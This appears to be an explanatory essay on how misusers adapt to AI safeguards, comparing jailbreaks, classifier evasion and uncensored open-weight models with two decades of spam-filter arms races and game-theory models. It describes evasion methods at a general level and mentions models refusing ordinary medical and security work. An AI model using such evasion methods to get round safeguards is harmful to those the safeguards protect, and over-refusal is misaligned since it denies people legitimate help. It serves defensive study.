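# How adversaries and ecosystems adapt to AI safety interventions over time

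## What does it mean to adapt to a safeguard?

In AI safety, a safeguard is any measure meant to stop, detect or trace misuse of an AI system or of its output. Companies that offer chatbots, coding assistants and image generators use safeguards against people who want help with fraud, malware, weapons or sexual images of children. An adversary, meaning a person who misuses AI, adapts to a safeguard when they act differently because of it. Some of the people a safeguard blocks adapt, so its success rate is not fixed. The share of misuse that a filter stops in its first week can be a poor guide to the share it stops a year later, after the people it blocks have had time to study it.

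### The safeguards in use

Refusal training changes the model itself. After a language model's first round of training on text, developers further adjust its weights, the numerical parameters that its behaviour depends on, so that it declines harmful requests. They train it on examples of good refusals, or they reward the kind of answer that people rate highly. Many also use adversarial training, in which they write attacks on their own model and train it to withstand them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, acknowledges in its review of these methods that current safety training changes surface behaviour but not the underlying capability. The right prompt can therefore still produce the harmful answer. Such a prompt is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests.

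A classifier is a separate automated system that labels inputs or outputs as allowed or blocked. Some developers give the text to a second language model and ask whether it is harmful. According to the Forum, this method tends to miss misuse that someone has split into harmless-looking steps or spread over several accounts. Other developers train a dedicated classifier, which takes longer to build but costs less to run and can check an answer while the model is still producing it. A linear probe costs even less to run. It is a very small classifier whose input is the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, and developers generally have to retrain it for each new model.

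Account enforcement covers some of that gap, because it looks at what a user does over time. Developers usually scale the response to the severity of what they find. They may withhold one reply, end the session, pass the case to a human reviewer, close the account or, at the extreme, call the police. But a banned person can open a new account under another name, so a ban's effectiveness depends on how well the company knows who its users are. This has led to interest in restricted access, where a company checks identity and purpose before it lets someone use a powerful model or a version with looser safeguards. A verified medical researcher, for instance, might get a model that discusses pathogens more freely.

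A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in a system's output, such as a slight bias in the choice of words, a faint pattern across the pixels of an image, or a small disturbance in a sound wave. Its only direct effect is to let someone with the right detector recognise the output after it has left the system, as long as nobody has removed the signal.

Email providers, social networks and other platforms filter content that they may have had no part in making. LinkedIn, for example, has cut views of low-quality AI posts by 40 per cent since April 2026, according to reporting by The Verge relayed in the *AI safety* feed of the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI. The same item reports that 42 per cent of LinkedIn posts were fully AI-written in July, up from 30 per cent in March. That count comes from GPTZero, which has an interest in the matter because it sells a detector of AI text. Both figures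 can be right, because a filter can reduce how often people see AI posts without changing what people post.

Developers usually combine several safeguards, an approach that the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls defence in depth. The first layer is training, the second is classifiers and monitoring around the running model, and the third is tools such as watermarks that trace output in the world. The last is society's ability to absorb harm. Layers help because one may stop an attempt that another misses. If three layers each stop 80 per cent of attempts, and their failures are unrelated, only 0.8 per cent of attempts get through all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

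The assumption that layers' failures are unrelated does not hold against a determined attacker. Clumsy misuse may well fail at one layer or another more or less at random, but a determined attacker searches for the one approach that passes all of them. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which attacks built to break each layer in turn defeated the whole stack. They also report developers' own figures for prompt injection (inputs written to circumvent a model's safeguards), which show that skilled attackers given ten attempts still get past safeguards about half the time. If the ten attempts were independent, each would succeed only about 7 per cent of the time, so a safeguard that looks strong against a single attempt can still be weak against repeated ones.

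The next full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, again found attack success rates falling but still relatively high. More safeguard technology is now in use, however. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling AI models while they run, and found that the underlying technology for fifteen of them is already in commercial use. Ansari adds that this readiness holds only where the company running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium skill.

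### Four responses to being blocked

When a shop refuses to sell beer to a sixteen-year-old, the teenager can borrow an older cousin's identity card (evade), pay an adult to go in (buy help), try the shop across town that never checks (move elsewhere), or go home without the beer (give up). People blocked by an AI safeguard have the same choices.

Researchers study evasion more than any other response, and it ranges from rewording a request to breaking it into parts. Buying help matters because people with a motive to attack then don't need the skill to get past a safeguard themselves. One capable person can find a way through and sell it to many who could not have found it. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the report's official release as carried by AAP, notes that underground marketplaces now sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an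 attack requires.

Displacement is the movement of misuse to another tool, provider, target or method after a safeguard blocks the first. Bengio and colleagues report that altered versions of freely downloadable image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This finding is consistent with displacement, but also with offenders going straight to the unguarded tools without ever being refused by another.

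Of the ways people respond to a safeguard, giving up leaves the least trace. In the company's records, a person who gives up after a refusal looks much like one who has gone to a competitor. This makes the benefit of a safeguard hard to measure, and studies of the attackers who persist will tend to make safeguards look less effective than they are.

### Adaptation and selection

Misuse can become harder to detect even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 requests a week for help with scam emails. Eighty are direct, and twenty are disguised as marketing exercises. The developer adds a classifier that blocks 90 per cent of the direct requests and 10 per cent of the disguised ones. If the senders keep writing as before, eight direct requests and eighteen disguised ones now get through, so the disguised share of successful misuse rises from 20 to 69 per cent.

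This is selection, in which a safeguard changes the mix of remaining misuse by removing some kinds more than others. In general, if a fraction *s* of misuse is disguised, and the safeguard lets through a fraction *d* of the disguised requests and *b* of the blunt ones, the disguised share afterwards is *sd* / (*sd* + (1 − *s*)*b*). This share is larger than *s* whenever *d* is larger than *b*, which means whenever disguise helps requests get past the safeguard.

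Now suppose thirty of the blunt senders learn from their refusals and start disguising their requests. Fifty disguised requests arrive each week and forty-five succeed, more than twice as many as before the classifier existed. This change in behavior is adaptation. In the first case, total misuse falls by about three quarters and no kind of misuse grows. Here it still falls by half, but the number of hard-to-catch cases rises. The share of misuse that is disguised can rise in either case, but a rise in the number of disguised cases suggests adaptation, provided that no new people have arrived.

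Real safeguards can easily produce selection and adaptation at once. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, when hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face take down a dangerous model, this is a significant barrier to many casual users, but motivated ones can still find copies elsewhere. The casual users drop out (selection) and the motivated ones change where they look (adaptation). There is thinner evidence on how far either process has made AI misuse harder to detect.

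### Why the attacker usually moves second

A developer has to commit to a safeguard before attackers respond to it. Once released, the safeguard stays the same until the next update, and anyone with an account can test attacks against it. Because attackers move second, they can design an attack with knowledge of the particular defence it faces, which is called an adaptive attack. The developer also has to anticipate every approach, since an attacker needs only one that works.

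In adversarial training, developers attack their own models before release. This helps, but they need specific examples of failure to train against, so they mostly close holes that someone has already found. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the result a "cat and mouse" game. In a conference talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, whose team at the UK's AI Security Institute tests safeguards, said that over two years each advance by defenders had led the team to more sophisticated attacks. Breaking one model took ten minutes, while breaking another released six months later took over seven hours.

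Attackers also learn from the safeguard itself. Someone who sends ten versions of a request and gets seven refusals and three answers learns something about where the boundary lies, and can base the next ten on the three that worked. A ban shows roughly how much one account can do before the company notices. Developers can reveal less by logging a suspicious request and reviewing it later instead of refusing immediately, but if the request was harmful, the attacker already has the answer. Attackers can also learn some things where no developer can observe them, because flaws found in a freely downloadable model sometimes carry over to similar closed ones.

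### False positives

A developer can't answer every new attack by blocking more, because a stricter safeguard also stops more people who have done nothing wrong. A legitimate request or text that a safeguard wrongly blocks or flags is called a false positive.

Because misuse is rare compared with ordinary use, even a fairly accurate classifier can flag far more innocent requests than malicious ones. If a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious, a classifier that catches 95 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will flag 95 malicious requests and 9,999 innocent ones. (These numbers are invented, but the general result doesn't depend on their exact values.) Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, and a company that banned an account on every flag would ban about 105 innocent users for each guilty one. If the developer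 made the classifier stricter, so that it caught 99 of the malicious requests but wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the rest, it would block four more malicious requests and roughly 40,000 more legitimate ones.

The people whom safeguards hinder are often those whose honest work resembles misuse. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of models that decline ordinary medical questions. Security researchers have made the same complaint about Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The French developer site Developpez.com reported in *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité* (2026) that tasks as simple as analysing code set off the model's filters. Those researchers are among the people best placed to find and repair the flaws that criminals exploit, so blocking them harms safety as well as business. Vetted access partly addresses this by letting a company relax its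 safeguards for users it has checked while keeping them strict for everyone else, but it requires users to prove who they are.

### Hosted and open-weight models

Nearly everything so far assumes a hosted model, one that runs on the developer's computers and answers requests sent over the internet. The developer can inspect each request, close accounts and change the safeguards overnight. In the summer of 2026, for example, a jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026) reported on 1 July, in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, that the model had returned with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. That figure doesn't measure how the model would fare against the next technique, but the repair reached every user at once.

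An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and then run or alter outside the developer's control. Most of the safeguards described above no longer apply once that happens, because a person who runs the model on their own hardware has no account for the developer to suspend and no reason to switch on a classifier. Refusal training remains in the weights, but further training on harmful examples, sometimes only dozens of them, can undo it. Developers have also tried "unlearning", which aims to suppress the dangerous knowledge itself, but Bengio and colleagues report that fewer than 100 training examples can reverse that as well. A model altered so that it no longer refuses requests is called an uncensored model. Ansari likewise finds that retraining removes safeguards inside a model, while controls on the surrounding platform can survive.

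Open release is also irreversible. Nobody can recall the copies, and a developer who later discovers a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone use it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, gives "irreversible release" its own heading among the gaps it identifies in regulation. The most promising technical measure so far is to filter dangerous material out of the training data before release, which leaves less for an attacker to unlock. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards. Filtering may also remove some useful knowledge, and it does not stop a user from supplying the missing material.

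The benefits of open-weight models include cheap access for people who could never afford to train a model and closer inspection by outsiders. For adaptation, their capability matters most. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best of them less than a year behind the leading closed models. If that holds, someone refused by a hosted model today can expect to find a comparable open-weight model within about a year, and anyone will be able to remove its refusals.

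## What did two decades of spam filtering show?

AI safeguards have been widely used for only a few years, which is too short to show where repeated adaptation leads. Email filters have a much longer record. In *Stopping Spam*, Goodman, Heckerman and Rounthwaite date the first spam email to 1978, when a marketing representative at Digital Equipment Corporation advertised a new computer to about 400 people on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. By 2005, spam made up more than two thirds of all email. Most spammers wanted money, and they could rarely reach a mailbox without passing a filter. Public archives hold millions of their messages, so researchers can track what spammers did each time the filters changed.

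### From keyword rules to botnets

The simplest filters apply rules that people write by hand. SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, gives each rule a score, adds up the scores of the rules a message matches, and labels the message spam if the total passes a threshold, usually 5. One rule matches common misspellings of "Viagra". Such rules are easy to write and understand, but SpamAssassin's are public, so spammers can read them.

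Microsoft researchers began work on learned filters in 1997. Instead of writing rules, the developer supplies examples of spam and of legitimate mail, and the filter estimates how much more often each word occurs in one than in the other. An early and popular kind, the naive Bayes filter, multiplies these ratios together:

odds of spam = prior odds × the product, over every word *w* in the message, of P(*w* | spam) / P(*w* | legitimate)

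A naive Bayes filter is "naive" because it treats each word as independent of the rest. Suppose the odds start even, and a message contains one word that is 20 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail and another that is 50 times as common. The odds of spam are now 1,000 to 1. If the sender adds ten words that are each twice as common in legitimate mail, the odds fall by a factor of 1,024, to slightly below even.

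Microsoft trained its first commercial spam filter on mail that twenty people had labelled by hand, then left it unchanged for many months because words such as "free" and "money" remained good indicators of spam. As filters spread, spammers dropped the obvious words and padded their messages with innocent ones. By 2007, Microsoft was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day at Hotmail, its free email service, to label a message they had received so that it could keep retraining the filter on current spam.

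Padding works far better when the sender can learn which words get past the filter. Lowd and Meek tested padding in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). According to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), they found that adding random or common words did not get spam past a naive Bayes filter. A word that is equally common in spam and legitimate mail does not change the filter's score. Spammers got feedback, according to the news site 150sec, by putting an invisible image in each message that loaded from their own server when someone opened it. By comparing thousands of variants, they could cut the padding from hundreds of words to fewer than thirty.

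Other spammers disguised the suspicious words, and evidently watched which disguises got through. In 2003, 5 per cent of the spam arriving at Hotmail replaced letters with numeric codes that mail programs display as ordinary text. Honest senders almost never do this, so filters could easily detect it, and by 2004 its share had fallen to zero. Breaking up a word with invisible formatting has many more variants, some hard to recognise, and its share rose from 7 to 15 per cent over the same period.

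Some spammers evaded text filters by sending their messages as pictures, which contain no words for a filter to count. A New York Times report carried by Taipei Times (2006) describes a campaign that promoted shares this way. It worked only briefly, because MessageLabs, a company that filters its clients' mail, computed a fingerprint of the pictures and blocked every copy. Spammers then varied each picture at random, and some cut it into pieces that the recipient's mail program put back together. Mail servers at the time were too slow to extract the text from every image.

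Spammers can easily rewrite a message, but changing where it comes from is harder. Providers therefore began to block the internet addresses of computers that sent spam. Most of these blocklists updated hourly, so some spammers bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one address before the next update. Others rented botnets, which are networks of home computers that a specialist has infected with malicious software. One operator charged $3 per computer per month. Providers also adopted sender authentication, which lets a mail server check that a message comes from the domain it names. At first, spammers used one such system, SenderID, more than legitimate senders did. They registered new domains and truthfully certified that their spam came from those domains.

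A spammer can also send from a stolen or bulk-registered account at a large mail service, since no provider can reasonably block everyone who uses Gmail. Google (2015) describes an arms race in which criminals adapt to each safeguard or look for systems that are still vulnerable. The company studied how sellers register accounts in bulk and used what it learned to raise the black-market price of Google accounts by 30 to 40 per cent.

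Spam grew from about 10 per cent of email in 1998 to as much as 80 per cent by 2007, yet only a small fraction of it reached readers, most of whom by then regarded it as an annoyance. Filter developers had to work constantly to keep that fraction small. A filter trained on recent spam did much better than one trained on mail even a few weeks old, and spammers adapted to some of Hotmail's new techniques within a week of deployment.

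### Which techniques died out

In 2006 Calton Pu and Steve Webb, computer scientists at Georgia Tech, published a study of how spammers' techniques rise and fall. They ran three years of archived spam through SpamAssassin and used 495 of its tests, each detecting one feature of a message, to chart how common each feature was each month. Irwin and Friedman, who later repeated the study in *Spam Construction Trends*, give the original sample as 38,889 messages a month, or about 1.4 million in all. Of the 495 features, 236 (48 per cent) disappeared or nearly did, 64 (13 per cent) persisted to the end of the period despite the filters, and the other 195 fluctuated or followed a mixed pattern.

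HTML disguises like those at Hotmail were among the techniques that declined, and Pu and Webb argued that effective filtering had led spammers to abandon them. Illegal characters in the subject line persisted, and Pu and Webb suspected that some condition in the wider email environment mattered more than the filters.

Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, tested these explanations. They took six releases of SpamAssassin from 2002 to 2009 and ran each of them on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010, so that they could compare the popularity of a technique before and after a rule against it appeared. Most techniques declined once a release could detect them, but some spread:

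| Technique | Year of the rule | Share of spam before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid Outlook-style message identifier | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Message in HTML only | 2003 | 28% | 18% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer gives a numeric address as its name | 2007 | 2% | 9% |

Guerra and colleagues interpret the decline of HTML disguises as support for Pu and Webb. The timing fits that interpretation a little awkwardly. The decline began at the end of 2003, and SpamAssassin had no rule against these disguises until 2004, so it can't have started the decline. Other filters may have, since Hotmail was detecting some of these tricks by the end of 2003.

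Among the techniques that spread, Guerra and colleagues list the ten most persistent, and half of these concern the name by which the sending computer identifies itself. A spammer can change a subject line in seconds but has less control over how thousands of home computers in a rented botnet identify themselves. These features may have become more common only because botnets did, regardless of the filters.

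Spammers reacted quickly where they could. The January 2007 release matched more than 65 per cent of the spam from 2006, the most of the six releases, but less than 30 per cent of the spam from 2007. The archive's messages came from spam traps, mailboxes that exist only to collect junk, so they include spam that a filter would have stopped. The fall is therefore good evidence that senders changed their methods or dropped out, and not merely that filters had hidden the easiest cases.

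Many spammers kept using old techniques. Even in 2010, the newest SpamAssassin release worked best on only 60 per cent of spam, and older releases did better on the rest, presumably because some senders were still using old bulk-mail software. SpamAssassin's maintainers also delete rules that seem obsolete, including 253 in the 2009 release, and Guerra and colleagues suspect that some spammers noticed this and returned to tactics from 2006. About 11 per cent of all messages evaded most of the releases. Most of these were from the earliest years of the archive and probably got through because the maintainers had already deleted the rules against them.

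The idea that filters breed tougher spam dates back to at least 2003, when Boing Boing's *Spam ecosystem breeding hardier UCE* compared filters to predators that cull the weak and leave "more virulent, hardier strains" of unsolicited commercial email (UCE) behind. It quoted a prediction by the anti-spam researcher John Graham-Cumming that HTML spam would fall sharply, that chatty plain text would replace it, and that volume would rise. HTML disguises did decline and volume did rise. But when researchers ran old and new filters on old and new mail in the mid-2000s, they found that the age of the mail made no material difference to the filters' performance. Spammers may have been rotating through techniques without making their mail harder to filter overall.

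Irwin and Friedman replicated Pu and Webb's study on 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007 and found a similar share of extinct techniques, 51 per cent. But Pu and Webb had not published how they grouped techniques, so Irwin and Friedman had to invent their own procedure, which makes the close agreement weaker confirmation than it looks.

### What spammers could afford

Whether a spammer bothers to adapt depends on what spam earns. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured this by infiltrating a working botnet and tracking the messages it sent. Over 26 days, almost 350 million messages led to 28 sales at an online pharmacy, according to KDnuggets' *Study shows how spammers cash in* (2008). That is one sale for every 12.5 million messages, whereas ordinary direct mail gets a response from about 2 per cent of recipients.

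A spam campaign makes money as long as the average profit per message, before sending costs, is greater than the cost of sending it. This campaign made 28 sales from 350 million messages, or one sale per 12.5 million. If the spammer keeps $50 from each sale before sending costs (an invented figure), the campaign breaks even at a sending cost of $4 per million messages. A filter that blocks half of the messages that used to get through lowers the break-even cost to $2 per million.

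Spammers can send more messages to make up for sales lost to filters. InformationWeek's *Our Take* points out that a filter that lets 10 per cent of spam through will let through twice as much if the volume doubles. But sending more doesn't raise the margin on each message, and once a message costs more to send than it earns, extra volume adds to the loss. Kanich and colleagues estimated that the whole botnet might bring in $3.5 million a year from pharmacy sales, with profits thin enough that new defences could hurt.

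Researchers therefore turned to the other things a spammer has to pay for. Spammers advertising pills and counterfeit goods usually worked on commission, sending the messages while a sponsor supplied the goods and took the payments. *Click Trajectories*, a 2011 study by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, traced every step of this business. *Show Me the Money*, a later talk by team members Kanich, Weaver and colleagues, gives the study's scale as 969 million spam emails. The researchers also bought from the advertised shops to see which banks took the money, making more than 100 purchases according to Dark Reading's *3 Banks Service Majority Of Spam-Driven Sales*.

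Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for 95 per cent of the products in the spam that researchers studied. A spammer can replace an infected computer for a few dollars, but a shop that loses its bank has to find another willing to process its card payments. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) notes that spammers rarely switched banks because switching was expensive. Discover's *How to Stop Spammers* reports the researchers' suggestion that Visa and Mastercard refuse to settle payments to the banks of known spammers, as they already did with some payments for online gambling.

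Brand owners and card networks went after these accounts in the markets for counterfeit drugs and software, and researchers tracked the effects over two years by making their own purchases. Google counts the disruption of these payments among the successes of its academic partners. Stefan Savage, who worked on both *Spamalytics* and *Click Trajectories*, says in USENIX's *Interview with Stefan Savage* that the security community's technical interventions had "played minor roles, at best". That seems too harsh on filters, which kept email usable and are one reason a spammer needed 12.5 million messages to make a sale.

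Fake accounts are a useful comparison because sellers could replace them quickly. Researchers spent about $5,000 on some 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers and built a classifier that recognised accounts registered from the same template. Twitter used it to suspend millions of accounts. Immediately afterwards, 90 per cent of newly bought accounts arrived already suspended. Two weeks later, 50 per cent did, and prices had not changed.

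Payment was a better point to attack, but attacking it did not end spam. Virus Bulletin warned in 2011 that spammers tend to recover from major setbacks. A few years later, in *Is Email Business Dying?*, Wang, Irani and Pu examined fifteen years of messages because falling volumes had led some observers to predict that spam would die out. They concluded that the spam business had become more erratic but was not dying.

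### AI-written spam

The largest change to spam since then is that AI now writes much of it. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) estimates that by April 2025 AI was writing at least 51 per cent of spam and 14 per cent of business email compromise, a fraud in which the sender poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. The team came from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda, a company that sells email security and so has an interest in the result.

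The researchers ran three detectors on hundreds of thousands of malicious emails sent from February 2022 to April 2025. Nobody can know for certain whether a given email is AI-written, but people almost certainly wrote the ones sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so any of those that a detector flagged counted as a false positive. The researchers also tested the detectors on AI-written emails of their own, and took the 51 per cent figure from the most precise of the three. The rise was uneven, with the technology site DIGIT reporting a sharp jump in March 2024 and fluctuation after July of that year.

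The Barracuda data can't show whether AI-written text gets past filters more easily or only reads better, because the sample contains only emails that Barracuda detected. If AI text were very good at evading the company's filters, the messages that got through would be missing from the count, and the 51 per cent figure would be too low.

Hao and colleagues found that attackers use AI to polish their writing and to produce several versions of the same message. Barracuda thinks this likely helps them evade detection (*Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI*, 2025). A Columbia announcement quotes the team as saying that attackers mainly use AI to fix typos and grammar, and have not changed their strategies (Wang, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, 2025).

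Laboratory tests have given mixed results on how well filters catch AI-written mail. When researchers had a language model reword spam, SpamAssassin classified up to 73.7 per cent of it as legitimate, whereas a simpler attack that swapped words using a dictionary succeeded at most 0.4 per cent of the time. Newer text classifiers have held up better. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes a detector by Nahmias and colleagues that was trained only on ordinary phishing and legitimate mail. Tested on 333 AI-written phishing emails aimed at particular people, it scored 91 per cent on F1, a measure that combines how much phishing a detector catches with how often its flags are right.

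*Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) also reports effective detection, but its sample was small and favorable to the detector. ChatGPT and Llama, an open-weight model, generated about 300 emails for the test, but only 88 were convincing enough to use because the models' refusal training interfered. An attacker with an uncensored model would not face this obstacle.

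The evidence that AI emails persuade people is more consistent. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), 54 per cent of recipients clicked a link in fully automated emails, the same share as for emails by human experts. Automation could make large campaigns up to 50 times more profitable, by the study's estimate. In the same study, an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, filtered 381 emails and detected 97.25 per cent of the phishing with no false positives.

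However, AI may help phishers more by personalizing emails than by improving their prose. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, an experiment with 7,700 participants, AI searched the web for each person's details and wrote to them individually. The click rate was almost triple that of generic phishing emails, which did about equally well whether a person or an AI had written them.

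Cost helps explain how spammers use these tools. The rewording that defeated SpamAssassin cost 0.17 cents per email, or $1,700 per million, but the pharmacy spammer in the example above could afford only about $4 per million. At those prices, a pill seller wouldn't have AI rewrite every message, but might have it write a few dozen versions and send each one millions of times. Individual rewriting makes sense for fraud in which one victim may lose thousands of dollars. As AI prices keep falling, it will become worthwhile for more kinds of spam. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia researchers, was fairly relaxed about AI spam as long as it stays text-based, but worried more about cloned voices and impersonation.

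### What carries over to AI safeguards

Spammers opened Hotmail accounts and sent themselves test messages until they learned how to beat the filter. Anyone with a chatbot account can probe its safeguards in much the same way, so AI developers should expect a classifier's success rate to fall after release, perhaps within weeks, unless they keep updating it. They should also be slow to retire old defences, since a defence that still works may be the reason an attack has vanished from the logs.

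Profit-driven misuse of AI should respond to costs much as spam did. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write scam messages in bulk, a safeguard that makes each message slightly more expensive can eliminate the profit. This reasoning doesn't apply to someone who wants help with a weapon. That person needs only one good answer and may be willing to spend months getting it, so a safeguard that stops 99 per cent of attempts could still be inadequate, even though that rate would be good for a spam filter.

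AI developers also learn less about their failures than mail providers do. A large mail provider has hundreds of millions of users, and when spam gets through, annoyed recipients can report it within minutes. With a chatbot, the person who receives a harmful answer is the one who asked for it. Any victims are elsewhere and may never know that an AI was involved. Developers see every request to their own hosted models, but they have far fewer reliable labels showing which ones they should have blocked.

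The biggest difference between spam filtering and AI safeguards may be displacement, where people who are blocked in one place move to another. A spammer who wants to reach Gmail users has to get past Gmail's filter, but someone whose request a chatbot refuses can try another model.

The payment studies suggest looking for things that misusers need and cannot quickly replace. Accounts alone are a poor candidate, because the Twitter sellers recovered quickly. But a fraudster who runs an uncensored model at home still has to send the messages and collect the money, and a mail provider or bank can block those steps without knowing which model wrote the text.

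## When does the contest settle, and when does it escalate?

Spammers dropped some techniques for good, kept others for years and sometimes seem to have returned to old ones. Computer scientists have built formal models that help explain when such contests are likely to settle or escalate. A contest settles when it reaches an equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its behavior alone. It escalates when each side's response gives the other a reason to respond again.

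### The attacker's choice

Suppose someone is deciding whether to attempt a scam that relies on a chatbot. Let *V* be what the attacker gains if the attempt works, *d* the probability that a safeguard detects and stops it, *L* the attacker's loss when caught (a closed account, say), and *c* the cost of trying. On average, the attempt pays if

(1 − *d*)*V* − *dL* > *c*

If *V* is $500, *L* is $100 and *c* is $50, the left side equals 500 − 600*d*, which exceeds 50 only when *d* is below 0.75. At a detection rate of 70 per cent, the attacker makes an average of $30 per attempt. At 80 per cent, the attacker loses $30 on average and should stop.

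If the developer raises *d* to 0.9, an unaided attempt loses $90 on average, so the attacker doesn't try. But if someone sells a method that lowers *d* to 0.4, an attempt earns $210 before the price of the method, and the attacker would pay up to that much for each use. When the safeguard caught half of unaided attempts, the same method was worth $60, because the attacker could already make $150 without it. A better safeguard can therefore create a market for evasion. The method's value stops rising once *d* passes 0.75, because an attacker without the method would then make no attempt and earn nothing.

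Attackers also differ in how much they stand to gain, and those with the most to gain keep trying as detection improves. Rearranging the inequality shows that an attempt pays only if *V* is greater than (*c* + *dL*) / (1 − *d*). With the same *L* and *c*, a detection rate of 70 per cent deters anyone who would gain less than $400, a rate of 90 per cent anyone who would gain less than $1,400, and a rate of 99 per cent anyone who would gain less than $14,900.

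Skill matters too, because it lowers *c*. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight release, shows that safeguards can deter opportunistic misusers even when sophisticated users know how to remove them.

Researchers can now estimate part of *c* directly. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models for the research organisation FAR.AI. Finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker pays this once and can then reuse the jailbreak until the developer blocks it. Over 100 requests, $278 comes to less than $3 each.

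### A filter that expects evasion

In the inequality, *d* is fixed, but in practice it depends on what both sides do. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary.

Adversary starts with a spam message *x* and can change it into *x′* at a cost *W*(*x*, *x′*), the sum of the costs of the individual changes. Adversary looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that will get the message past the filter, and makes them only if their total cost is less than the fixed value of getting a blocked message through. A spammer won't edit a message so heavily that it no longer sells anything. Classifier gains from each correct label and loses from each mistake, and it loses far more by blocking a legitimate message than by letting spam through.

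An ordinary naive Bayes filter estimates how often spammers write a message like *x′*. Dalvi and colleagues built a filter that instead estimates how often spammers write any message that they would send as *x′*. In symbols, it replaces P(*x′* | spam) with the sum of P(*x* | spam) over every *x* that the spammer would send as *x′*. Messages that only just look innocent become suspicious, because the disguises that take the least effort tend to produce such messages.

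They tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. When the simulated spammer could add up to twenty words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481 spam messages, compared with 94 when they were unaltered. The new filter missed 93 of the padded messages and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the new one missed 164.

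The new filter had a large advantage in this test because its designers gave it the spammer's exact costs and strategy, while the simulated spammer was still attacking the old filter. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep responding, the contest never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. After spammers used a set of innocent words, the retrained filter stopped treating those words as innocent. Spammers then dropped the words, so the next retrained filter treated them as innocent again. Guerra and colleagues suspected a similar cycle among real spammers after SpamAssassin's maintainers deleted old rules.

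Dalvi and colleagues prove that a simple version of this kind of contest, in which each possible change to a message either carries a one-unit penalty or is impossible, always has an equilibrium. They leave the general case open. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) overstates their result when it cites them for the view that such contests have "no fixed equilibrium".

### Announcing the rule first

AI developers usually have to commit first, and economists call a game with this structure a Stackelberg game. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies a version in which one player publishes a classifier and the other can then alter their features, at a cost, to get a better result. Acceptance is worth +1 and rejection −1, so people gain 2 by turning a rejection into an acceptance, and they alter their features only if it costs them less than 2.

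They give the example of a school that admits children partly by how many books their parents own, because this predicts success at school. But parents can buy more books to get their children in. Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, and a place is worth the price of 40 books to any family (the numbers are invented). If the school requires 100 books, families with 70 will buy 30 more. If it requires 140, only families that already have more than 100 will find it worthwhile to reach that number, so the school admits exactly the children it wanted.

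But a family with 110 books now has to buy 30 more that nobody will read. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, use the term "social burden" for the money or effort that deserving people must spend to be accepted. They prove that, within a broad class of assumptions about how applicants behave, assuming perfect rationality leads a designer to choose a rule with the highest social burden. A chatbot developer who sets a classifier for the most determined attacker may likewise make a nurse or security researcher justify ordinary questions.

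Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal rule when costs are separable, meaning that the cost of a change equals a score for where the person ends up minus a score for where they started. The price of extra books works this way. For general costs, they proved that even closely approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for large problems. The cost of disguising a chatbot request probably isn't separable, because a disguise that suits one harmful request may not suit another.

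### When a model changes its own data

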